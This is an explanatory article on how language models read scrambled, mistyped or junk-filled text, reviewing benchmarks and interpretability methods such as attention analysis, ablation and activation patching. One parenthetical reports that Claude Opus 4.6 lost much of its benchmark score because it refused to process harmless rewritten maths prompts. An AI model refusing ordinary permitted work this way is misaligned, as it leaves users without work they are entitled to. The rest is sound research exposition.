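# How language models read garbled text: filtering out irrelevant tokens and combining relevant ones

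## How a language model reads text, and the ways text gets garbled

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. They learn this from enormous collections of mostly clean writing, yet they often answer questions correctly about text that is misspelled, scrambled, chopped into fragments or mixed with junk. In an early test, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters within words of a news report so that it began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which of four golfers had won the Masters. GPT-4 correctly picked Jon Rahm.

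A person can solve "oJn amRh" by rearranging the letters. A language model can't do this directly because its input arrives in larger chunks, which scrambling breaks up. What happens inside the model between the scrambled sentence and the right answer?

### From letters to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. A token is a word, part of a word, or a single character, and every token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary by merging characters that often occur side by side, so common words get their own entries and rare words are split into several tokens. The standard tokenization is the split that the tokenizer normally produces and that the model was trained on.

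Garbling a word can change how the tokenizer splits it. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models in which "relationship" is a single token. Moving a few inner letters gives "relatinioshp", which isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into several shorter pieces. The two spellings look similar, but the model's input doesn't preserve that similarity. Each token enters as a number, which the model exchanges for a vector (a long list of numbers) learned in training, and this lookup doesn't compare spellings. Wei and colleagues found that, before the first layer, the vector of a scrambled word's last fragment bore no relation to the vector of the intact word, whether the scrambling was mild or severe.

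Garbling also changes the number of tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, describe a school-maths question that typing errors lengthened from 48 tokens to 63. The extra length is probably not the main problem. When they padded questions with fillers such as "um", the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 69.4% to 68.6%, while wrong-key typos that added about as many tokens reduced it to 64.2%. Surprisingly, swapped letters broke up words just as much but reduced accuracy only to 68.2% in this comparison. Better evidence that breaking up words matters comes from their analysis of 4,160 examples, in which it was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

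### Inside the network

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the vector of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, so no layer deletes a junk token outright. The token keeps its place in the sequence, and its effect on the rest of the text depends on how much of its information reaches other positions.

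Attention heads do the carrying. A head copies information to the current position from earlier ones (and from the current position itself), in proportions known as attention weights. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output the head then adds at $i$, are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j W_O .$$

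The head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$: a query $q_i=x_iW_Q$ at the current position, and a key $k_j=x_jW_K$ and a value $v_j=x_jW_V$ at each position it can draw on. Training sets the matrices $W$, and $d$ is the dimension of the query. The head reads from positions whose keys match the query well, since a good match gives a high weight, and the values determine what it copies from there.

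Suppose one useful token has a score ($q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$) of 5 and twenty junk tokens each have a score of 0. The useful token then gets a weight of about 0.88, and the junk tokens share the other 0.12. If the useful token's score drops to 2, its weight falls to about 0.27 and the junk tokens share about 0.73. Every token gets some weight because the exponential is never zero. A token's influence also depends on its value vector, so a junk token whose value vector is close to zero can get a lot of weight and add almost nothing to the head's output. A head can also put most of its weight on the right word and still copy something useless because the word itself is damaged.

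Both sums stop at $i$, so at each token a decoder model can use only that token and the ones before it. At the first fragment of "relatinioshp", the model has no access to the rest of the word, and it can combine all the fragments only at the last one or later. The order of a prompt matters for the same reason. Cao and colleagues put the question and the four golfers' names before the scrambled report. If GPT-4 has the usual design (OpenAI has not published it), its attention heads could already use the correctly spelled "Jon Rahm" when the model processed "oJn amRh", which made the report easier to decipher than it would have been without the names.

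The other part of each layer, the MLP layer, processes each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, responds to some pattern in the residual stream $x$ and adds a vector in proportion to its response. Together, the neurons add $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. To join two fragments of a word, a head must therefore bring information about the earlier fragment to the later position before any neuron there can respond to the combination.

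The model predicts the next token at the last position of the prompt, called the prediction position. A final matrix turns the residual stream at that position into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

### Kinds of damage

Experimenters garble text in many ways. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) alone used more than twenty, sorted by operation (reordering, inserting, deleting) and by unit (characters, words, sentences). To understand what happens inside a model, it is more useful to look at how the garbling changes the tokens. Here are the main kinds, applied to the sentence "The committee approved the budget on Friday".

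| Kind | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scrambling | The cmmotteie apoprevd the bgdeut on Fdiray | damages words |
| Typos | The committee approvrd the budget on Friday | damages words |
| Splitting into characters | T h e c o m m i t t e e a p p r o v e d … | damages words as tokens, though every letter survives |
| Deletion or replacement | The _ approved the _ on Friday | removes words |
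| Word shuffling | budget Friday the on approved committee The | damages order |
| Inserted symbols or fillers | The , committee um approved ! the budget on Friday | adds junk |
| Distractors | The committee approved the budget on Friday. Its chair owns two bicycles. | adds readable junk |

How bad garbled text looks is a poor guide to how much information it has lost. A wrong-key typo looks milder than scrambling a word's inner letters, but it replaces a letter, whereas scrambling keeps them all. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, hypothesized that scrambling makes few English words indistinguishable, and examined the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. "Form" and "from" do become indistinguishable, but such pairs should mostly appear in sentences different enough for the context to show which word the writer meant.

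Some tests combine several kinds of garbling. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites competition maths problems in thirteen ways. One reverses the order of the words, which leaves most of them whole, and another reverses the letters inside each word, which breaks them. One of the harshest interleaves two problems letter by letter, which breaks the words of both and puts pieces of one problem between pieces of the other.

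Added junk can be meaningless or readable. *ArithmAttack* (2025) tests the meaningless kind by inserting random punctuation marks into maths problems while leaving every word unchanged. Accuracy fell as the noise increased in all eight models tested. Distractors, which are readable text irrelevant to the question, are harder to study because somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues address this by building each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps and injecting distractors at controlled points. They also find that models are sensitive to the distractors.

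An older and better-known result, from the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, looks less reliable. It showed that adding irrelevant clauses to maths questions greatly reduced models' accuracy. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large loss reappeared, but removing ambiguous questions shrank it drastically. In many cases, the models seem to have used the extra clause because it might well have been relevant.

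Machine-searched strings are another kind of garbled text, and they don't start from a readable sentence. An algorithm searches for a string that models respond to as they would to a given clean text, and the result looks like gibberish to people.

A keyword is a token of the garbled text that also occurs in the clean version, and a noise token is one that does not. Inserting punctuation preserves all the keywords, and shuffling more or less does too. Full letter scrambling preserves hardly any. In the golf report, the year 2023 survived but most of the words did not. So an explanation that works for inserted punctuation may not apply to scrambled letters, and findings about one do not automatically support findings about the other.

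### What models can do with garbled text

The golf question was one of 346 that Cao and colleagues took from news quizzes of March to August 2023, too recent for the models to have memorised the stories. With clean reports GPT-4 answered 97.69% correctly. With every word fully scrambled it answered 93.35%, which comes to 15 more mistakes. That sounds close to perfect, but a third condition takes some of the shine off. When random letters replaced the real ones, GPT-4 still scored 62.14%, far above what blind guessing among four options would give, so many of the questions hardly needed the report. Cao and colleagues therefore worked out how much of the report's contribution survived the scrambling:

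$$\frac{93.35-62.14}{97.69-62.14}\approx 87.8\% .$$

On the same measure, GPT-3.5-turbo kept 65.6% and Meta's Llama-2-70b kept 34.3%. GPT-4 could also restore the sentences to their original form, a task with no answer options to guess from, and it removed over 95% of the letter-by-letter differences from the clean text.

Cao and colleagues could not determine why GPT-4 was so much better than the other models. One of their guesses was that training data already contain many errors, and a small experiment they ran is consistent with this. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 extra training on Wikipedia text in which some of the words were scrambled. It then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180b, a model about fourteen times its size that had not received this extra training. Large models may therefore owe some of their skill with garbled words to the errors in their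 training text.

Results from 2026 pull in two directions. On the rewritten competition problems of Golikov and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of accuracy on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Models with downloadable weights did far worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and two others fell to zero on treatments that break words into single characters. (Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the prompts.)

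Zhu and colleagues made a seemingly much gentler change, altering one character in one word out of ten. When the altered character was a wrong-key typo, GPT-5.4's accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. These GPT-5.4 figures come from a small sample, but the smaller models, tested on 1,000 examples per benchmark, show the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 56.9% when neighbouring letters were swapped, but only to 84.0% when the only change was added filler.

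A model can cope with reversed words and interleaved letters yet stumble over a few typos. This must be partly because the changes destroy different information. Every rewriting in the Golikov test is reversible, and the prompt explained nearly all of the rules, so a capable model could decode the problem in writing before solving it. That ability is different from extracting meaning from damaged tokens in a single pass through the network.

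The typos came with no rule, and some of them hit numbers, which Cao and colleagues had left unchanged. If a typo turns 14 into 41, the result is still a valid number, so no reader, human or machine, can tell that anything went wrong. In the four smaller models that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a letter-swap typo turned a right answer wrong 77% of the time when it hit a numeral and 33% of the time when it hit something else. Some of the loss from typos is therefore due to missing information rather than bad reading, though 33% is still a high failure rate for words that a person would read without slowing down.

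### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five accounts of what goes on inside the model when it does succeed, and they overlap in places.

- Models keep the keywords and discard the noise, so that the answer rests on whatever tokens came through undamaged.
- Attention heads do the selecting, by giving most of their weight to the relevant positions and copying little from the others.
- Models rebuild damaged words from their pieces, until the vector at the last fragment resembles that of the intact word.
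- Repair is spread across the network, with many heads and neurons in many layers each contributing a little.
- Noise is never fully filtered out, and what remains of it goes on affecting the answer even when the answer is right.

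## How researchers test which tokens a model uses

Each of the five accounts makes a claim about which tokens an answer depends on or where in the network the useful information sits. A correct answer doesn't show either, so researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with it. Later studies disagree partly because they used different methods. The methods are easier to understand when they are all applied to the same garbled sentence, "The capital of Frnace zq is".

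A model that copes with the garbling should continue with "Paris". Suppose the tokenizer splits "Frnace" into "Fr", "n" and "ace", and makes one token of everything else, including the junk "zq". The last word, "is", then occupies the prediction position. Four tokens are keywords ("The", "capital", "of", "is"). The other four count as noise tokens, yet three of them carry the name of the country. (The split and all the numbers for this sentence are illustrative.)

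### Attention weights

The easiest method is to read the attention weights at the prediction position. Suppose one head gives 0.70 to "ace" and 0.02 to "zq". These weights show that this head, in this layer, drew mostly on the position of "ace". They don't establish that the model as a whole identified the country and ignored the junk. In 2019 researchers argued over whether such weights explain a model's answer.

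Heatmaps of attention weights were once a popular way to explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explained decisions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both ideas, mainly on recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. The measures agreed only weakly. On film reviews, for example, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing the word was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found some. In one negative review, the real weights highlighted "waste", but an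 alternative set that highlighted "was" gave effectively the same prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested trained text classifiers by setting the largest attention weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. In their main model, this left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

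They also found that when a network mixed information between words before the attention layer, they often had to remove a large share of the positions to change its decision. Without such mixing, far fewer removals were enough. This mixing matters even more in transformers, where it happens in every layer. By the middle of the network, the vector at "zq" may contain more information about France than about "zq", so a head that attends to it is not necessarily attending to junk.

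In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether attention improved performance on these tasks. On three of six datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered the score by less than 0.01 out of 1, so those datasets could reveal little about whether attention explains a model's predictions. For the other three, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the learned weights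 contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models that made similar predictions with quite different attention. They concluded that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model computes.

The dispute has since settled. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the later work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention maps help researchers generate hypotheses, which they must then test by intervening on the heads.

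None of the three 2019 papers tested a decoder-only transformer, but a recent experiment on such models suggests the same conclusion. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed every attention head in four small models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but none of the models improved overall. The evidence is limited because they confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and the results for two of the models rest on two runs each. They also changed all the heads at once, so which tokens one particular head attends to could still matter a great deal.

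Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that improve on raw attention weights with little extra computation. These methods also account for the size of the vector a head copies, so a high weight on a very small vector no longer looks important. Even so, a weight of 0.70 on "ace" is a good reason to investigate that head but weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

### Deleting one token

A more direct test is to delete a token and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. For token $x_i$ in the text $x$,

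$$\text{importance}(x_i)=p(\text{Paris}\mid x)-p(\text{Paris}\mid x\text{ without }x_i).$$

A token's importance is how much the probability of the answer drops when the token is deleted. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.60 with the full sentence, 0.10 without "ace" and 0.58 without "zq", then "ace" has an importance of 0.50 and "zq" has an importance of 0.02. Deletion is an intervention, so it shows that the change in the text caused the change in the output. It doesn't show what happened inside the network, and the importance score can be misleading.

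Deleting a token makes the text unusual in a new way. Without "ace", the sentence becomes "The capital of Frn zq is", and every later token moves one place earlier. Some of the fall in probability may come from this new damage rather than the missing information. Replacing the token with a filler keeps the length the same, but neutral fillers are hard to find. Dangal and Shakya used a newline in one of their experiments, and acknowledge that newlines have a meaning for some models.

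The opposite error is also possible, in which a model keeps its answer after losing words it should need. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed whichever word seemed least important, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. To save time, they estimated importance from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's vector. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", although the procedure should have left the important words. The model still had the paragraph containing the answer and still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

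On the same reading test, a version of the procedure that looked for the shortest possible questions reduced them to 2.3 words on average. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions and 81 on the full ones. Another question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The procedure removed the word "Broncos" first, even though the paragraph named the practice grounds of both teams.

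Importance scores could also change abruptly. In one question, removing a single supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense, so high confidence in an answer isn't evidence that the remaining words support it. When they trained the models to be less certain about shortened inputs, the reading model's questions stopped shrinking at about five words, and its accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The models were much weaker than today's and were not chat models, but the problem applies wherever the shortened text is unlike anything in training, including when deletion scores are computed for strings found by automated search.

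Deleting tokens one at a time can also hide the importance of redundant tokens. Suppose the sentence were "The capital of Frnace, where the French live, is". The model can use either "French" or the fragments of "Frnace", so deleting only one of them barely changes the prediction. Both words then look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them. Deleting both together would reveal this, but a text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible subsets, more than a million for 20 tokens, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

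### Decoding internal states into words

Researchers can use deletion without looking inside the model. In the next group of methods, they try to interpret the residual stream at each layer.

The best known is the logit lens. Normally the model applies its final matrix, $W_U$, only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, to the residual stream $x^{(l)}$ after layer $l$:

$$\text{logits}^{(l)}=\text{norm}(x^{(l)})\,W_U,$$

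where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. At the position of "is", the top word might be "the" after layer 10 and "Paris" after layer 20. That would show that the residual stream already points towards the answer well before the end.

The logit lens is less helpful at the position of "ace", because the model's task at every position is to predict the next token. The lens therefore tends to give words that could follow "France", rather than "France" itself. Researchers can find out which word the model has read by comparing the residual stream with the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have when they enter the network. If the closest embedding is the one for "France", the model has in some sense identified a word that the tokenizer did not produce, which is called word recovery.

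Both kinds of decoding assume that the middle layers represent words in much the same way as the last layer or the first. If they don't, the decoded words can be meaningless even though the middle layers contain the information. A variant called the tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a learned adjustment.

A clear result can also mislead, because it shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) identified another problem with applying the logit lens to a single layer's output. In the model studied, late MLP layers often lowered the score of the leading answer, partly cancelling what earlier layers had added. A layer may therefore raise the score of "Paris" sharply but have little effect on the final output.

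### Comparing clean and garbled runs

To see how closely a damaged word comes to resemble the intact one, researchers can run the model on both versions of the sentence and compare the internal vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, $u$ would be the residual stream at "ace", the last fragment of the damaged word, and $v$ would be the residual stream at "France" in the clean sentence. If the similarity starts near 0 and rises to 0.9 over the first ten layers, the model seems to be rebuilding the word.

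But even unrelated words can have a similarity of 0.9. Suppose that all vectors in a layer share a common part of length 3, and that each word adds its own part of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Two unrelated words then have a similarity of $9/(9+1)=0.9$. So researchers need a baseline, such as the similarity between "ace" and "Spain" in the same position. And even if "ace" is much closer to "France" than to "Spain", the small remaining difference between "ace" and "France" could be the part that later layers use.

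### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To test for word recovery, they might collect the residual streams at the last fragments of thousands of damaged words, label each word by whether it names a country, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also works on words it wasn't trained on, the model's internal states contain information about whether a damaged word names a country. Probes can find information that decoding misses, because they don't depend on how the first or last layer represents words.

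Because probes are flexible, a probe with enough training may learn to solve the task itself by combining clues that the model never combines. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues describe retraining the probe on randomized labels. If it does nearly as well, its original success is weak evidence about the model.

Even a good probe shows only a correlation. The network may encode the fact that "Frnace" is a country but not use that information to answer "Paris". Researchers can check by removing the probe's direction from the residual stream and seeing whether the answer changes.

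### Ablation

In ablation, researchers switch off a component, usually an attention head or a whole layer, and measure how the model's predictions change. To switch it off, they replace its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). If the logit of "Paris" falls from 15 to 12 when they switch off one head, that head was helping to produce the answer.

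*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies a more selective version to corrupted texts. It leaves the chosen heads running but forces them to spread their attention equally over all available positions. At "is", the eighth token, each position would get a weight of 1/8. The heads still copy information but can't give one position more weight than another, which makes this a good test of whether the answer depends on selection.

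A large loss can be hard to interpret. A head can perform several functions, as Kadem and Zheng point out, so ablation may show that it matters without showing why. The replacement values can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Zeros are especially likely to do this, because components seldom output anything close to zero.

A small loss is even more misleading, because the rest of the network can compensate for the ablated part. McGrath and colleagues found that this compensation can be strong when they tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let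 all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

Later layers were making up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer's logit, and the late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit did so less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named the increase in later attention the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

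In the example, suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit of "Paris", but a later head contributes 2 more once the first is gone. The logit falls by only 1, and the first head looks a third as important as it was. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}=-1-(-3)=2 .$$

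Researchers found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head made the right answer more likely.

Some of this self-repair is a side effect of scaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for around 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, ablation with zeros had this amplifying effect on every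 token they examined, and resample ablation had it on about 91% of them.

Other components do very little until something else fails. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for a task in which the model must supply the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find them by ablating heads one at a time, but this separated them from other heads only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 after the three main heads for the task were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied Pythia-410M by removing ten heads, one after another, that retrieve information from earlier in the text. It reports that the backup response grew as more heads were removed, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

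"Repair" may not be the right word for this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components already counteract each other in the intact model, and that ablation simply removes one side. On either view, a component can matter a great deal even if ablating it has little effect. Ablating components in groups helps reveal this, much as deleting tokens in groups does. Self-repair here means making up for damage to the network, but the same components don't necessarily repair damaged words.

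### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the matching state from another run. This can show more precisely what the state contributes than removing it would, because the replacement carries specific information.

Take the clean sentence, "The capital of France is", and measure by how much the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome". Say the gap is 6 in the clean run and 2 in the garbled one. Now copy the residual stream at "France" after layer 5 of the clean run into the position of "ace" in the garbled run, and let the remaining layers continue. If the gap rises to 5, the patch has restored

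$$\frac{5-2}{6-2}=75\%$$

of what the garbling destroyed. Researchers can repeat this for every layer and position. If patching at "ace" works only in early layers and patching at "is" works only in later ones, the information about the country has moved from one position to the other in between.

Researchers can also patch a state from the garbled run into the clean one to see how much damage it does. The two directions can give different results. If two heads each carry enough information for the answer, spoiling either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Restoring only one head in a garbled run also changes little when the answer needs both.

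A successful patch from the clean run shows where a correct representation of "France" would be useful, but the model may never have produced one in the garbled run. A better test of word recovery would be to copy the state at "ace" from the garbled run into "The capital of Spain is", at the position of "Spain". If the answer changes from "Madrid" to "Paris", the model must have built a usable representation of France from the fragments.

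Positions are also hard to match, because "Frnace" has three tokens and "France" has only one. The natural choice is to patch the last fragment, "ace", but this misses the combined word if the model puts the pieces together one position later. Self-repair can distort the result here too, because later layers recompute after a patch. Researchers can limit this with path patching, which changes only the information that travels along chosen connections between components.

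### Attention masking

Attention masking blocks the flow of information between chosen positions. To stop "is" from attending to "ace", researchers set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The token keeps its place in the text, so masking avoids some of the problems of deletion. Researchers can also mask more selectively, for instance by blocking the connection only in layers 10 to 15, or by preventing the fragments of a word from attending to one another.

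If the model no longer answers "Paris", it needed that route. If it still does, the information may have reached "is" indirectly. "zq" comes after "ace" and can attend to it, so information about France can move from "ace" to "zq" in an early layer and from "zq" to "is" in a later one. To rule this out, researchers have to block every position after "ace" from attending to it, in every layer. Even this doesn't remove all information about the country, because the model can still read "Fr" and "n".

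Masking a token also has the side effect of amplifying the others, because the remaining attention weights must still sum to one. Serrano and Smith's test, the nearest equivalent in the 2019 dispute, rescaled the weights in the same way, but in only one attention layer. In a transformer, the rescaling happens in every masked layer, and the effects can build up.

### How strong each kind of evidence is

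The table starts with methods that only observe the model and ends with methods that change it. The last four provide causal evidence, and those lower in the table generally identify the cause more precisely. Good controls can matter more than a method's place in the ranking.

| Method | Evidence | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Correlational | A head drew mostly on this position | The copied vector may be unimportant, or contain information from other tokens |
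| Cosine similarity | Correlational | The damaged word's state resembles the intact word's | Unrelated words may look similar too |
| Decoding into words | Correlational | A recognizable word or answer is present at this layer | The model may not use it, or later layers may cancel it |
| Linear probe | Correlational | The state contains information about a property | The probe may solve the task itself, and the model may not use the information |
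| Deleting a token | Causal, for the text | The output depends on this token | The shortened text is unusual, and redundant tokens look unimportant |
| Ablation | Causal, for a component | The output depends on this head or layer | Other components compensate, and the network may enter an unnatural state |
| Attention masking | Causal, for a route | Information needed for the answer travels between these positions | Information takes detours, and the remaining weights grow |
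| Activation patching | Causal, for a particular state | This state carries information that changes the answer | A clean patch can supply what the garbled run never had |

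## The case that models keep keywords and discard noise

The simplest account of how a model copes with garbled text is that it works out the meaning from the intact words and ignores the rest, without repairing anything. This wouldn't work well for "The capital of Frnace zq is", where the most important word is damaged. It is more promising for text in which most of the important words are intact but scattered among junk.

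Earlier work on clean text makes it plausible that models keep keywords and discard noise. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia passages whose first half they had altered, then measured how much less that half helped the models predict the next 256 tokens. Keeping only the nouns and verbs removed 13% of the usual benefit, and keeping only the nouns removed 20%. But predicting the next word of an article is a much less exacting task than answering a question about one particular sentence.

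The best evidence that models treat garbled text this way comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They studied strings found by automated search and concluded that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. An article from the National University of Singapore, where several of the researchers work, made the stronger claim that the gibberish was "effectively ignored" (NUS Computing, *How AI Models Learn to Read*, 2025).

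### From a sentence to gibberish

To make a string, Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of an ordinary sentence and inserted some exclamation marks. An algorithm then swapped one token at a time, looking for swaps that made two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, more likely to reconstruct the original sentence. One of the originals was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." The string that the search produced begins

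```
(alt+eqn={\\>; {};The\\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc.
```

and ends

```
weekestig %}20% durch'),png encrypt render \"OK GoldMine.",preventDefault
```

Most of the important words are still in the garbled text. "Stock", "20%", "last" and "GoldMine" are easy to spot, and "price" and "week" are visible with junk attached to them. "Of", "increased" and "by" are gone. The junk is computer code, punctuation and scraps of German, and nothing in it obviously indicates that the price went up rather than down.

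### Answering questions about the strings

The search rewarded reconstruction, so successful reconstruction would be only weak evidence that models can use the strings for anything else. Duan and colleagues therefore gave models a string found by the search, followed by a question in plain English. They used two datasets of 100 contexts each.

SynContextQA consists of statements about invented companies and people, so that models can't answer from memory. In one example, the context is that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and the questions are what initiative it launched and which company launched it. The dataset favors models that rely on keywords. The second question repeats almost everything in the context except the company's name, so a model can answer it by spotting a company name in the gibberish.

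SimGSM8K is harder. It contains easy maths problems from GSM8K, and a model must calculate the answers. In one, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The total number of arms, 49, does not appear in the text.

The table gives the fraction of correct answers. "Shuffled" is the search's starting point, with the original words in random order and exclamation marks added.

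| Model | SynContextQA, clean | Searched | Shuffled | SimGSM8K, clean | Searched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models used in the search | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
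| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The last row matters most. A string that merely exploited some quirk of Mistral or Vicuna shouldn't help GPT-4o, yet the five models that played no part in the search averaged 0.80 on SynContextQA, against 0.98 for clean text. On SimGSM8K they averaged 0.54, against 0.88. (The 61.6% that NUS Computing gives as the accuracy on the maths problems is really the share of clean accuracy that the models kept.)

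This ability doesn't seem to come from chat training. The plain pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.38 and 0.42 on the searched maths problems when given eight solved examples in clean English.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 instructions rewritten as searched strings, leaving the answers in clean English. These models won 47–52% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on clean instructions. The strings evidently preserve much of what is useful for instruction training, but this result doesn't show how a model reads them.

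### Which tokens matter

To find out which parts of a string a model uses, Duan and colleagues deleted each token in turn and measured

$$I(x_i)=\lVert h(x_{1:n})-h(x_{1:n}\setminus x_i)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the string and $h$ is the final layer's vector at the last position. The further the vector moves when a token disappears, the more important the token. They then ranked the tokens within each string. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reading the SimGSM8K strings, most keywords ranked high and most noise tokens ranked low. Duan and colleagues took this as evidence that the model extracts the keywords and filters out the rest. (They also present evidence that models then work out the keywords' proper order.)

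The ranking is a real finding, but it gives only limited support for the conclusion. The researchers describe the model as paying more attention to keywords, but they measured the effect of deletion, and their formula doesn't include attention weights. Deletion tests also have the usual problem that the shortened text is strange in a new way, and this problem is worse when the text was already strange.

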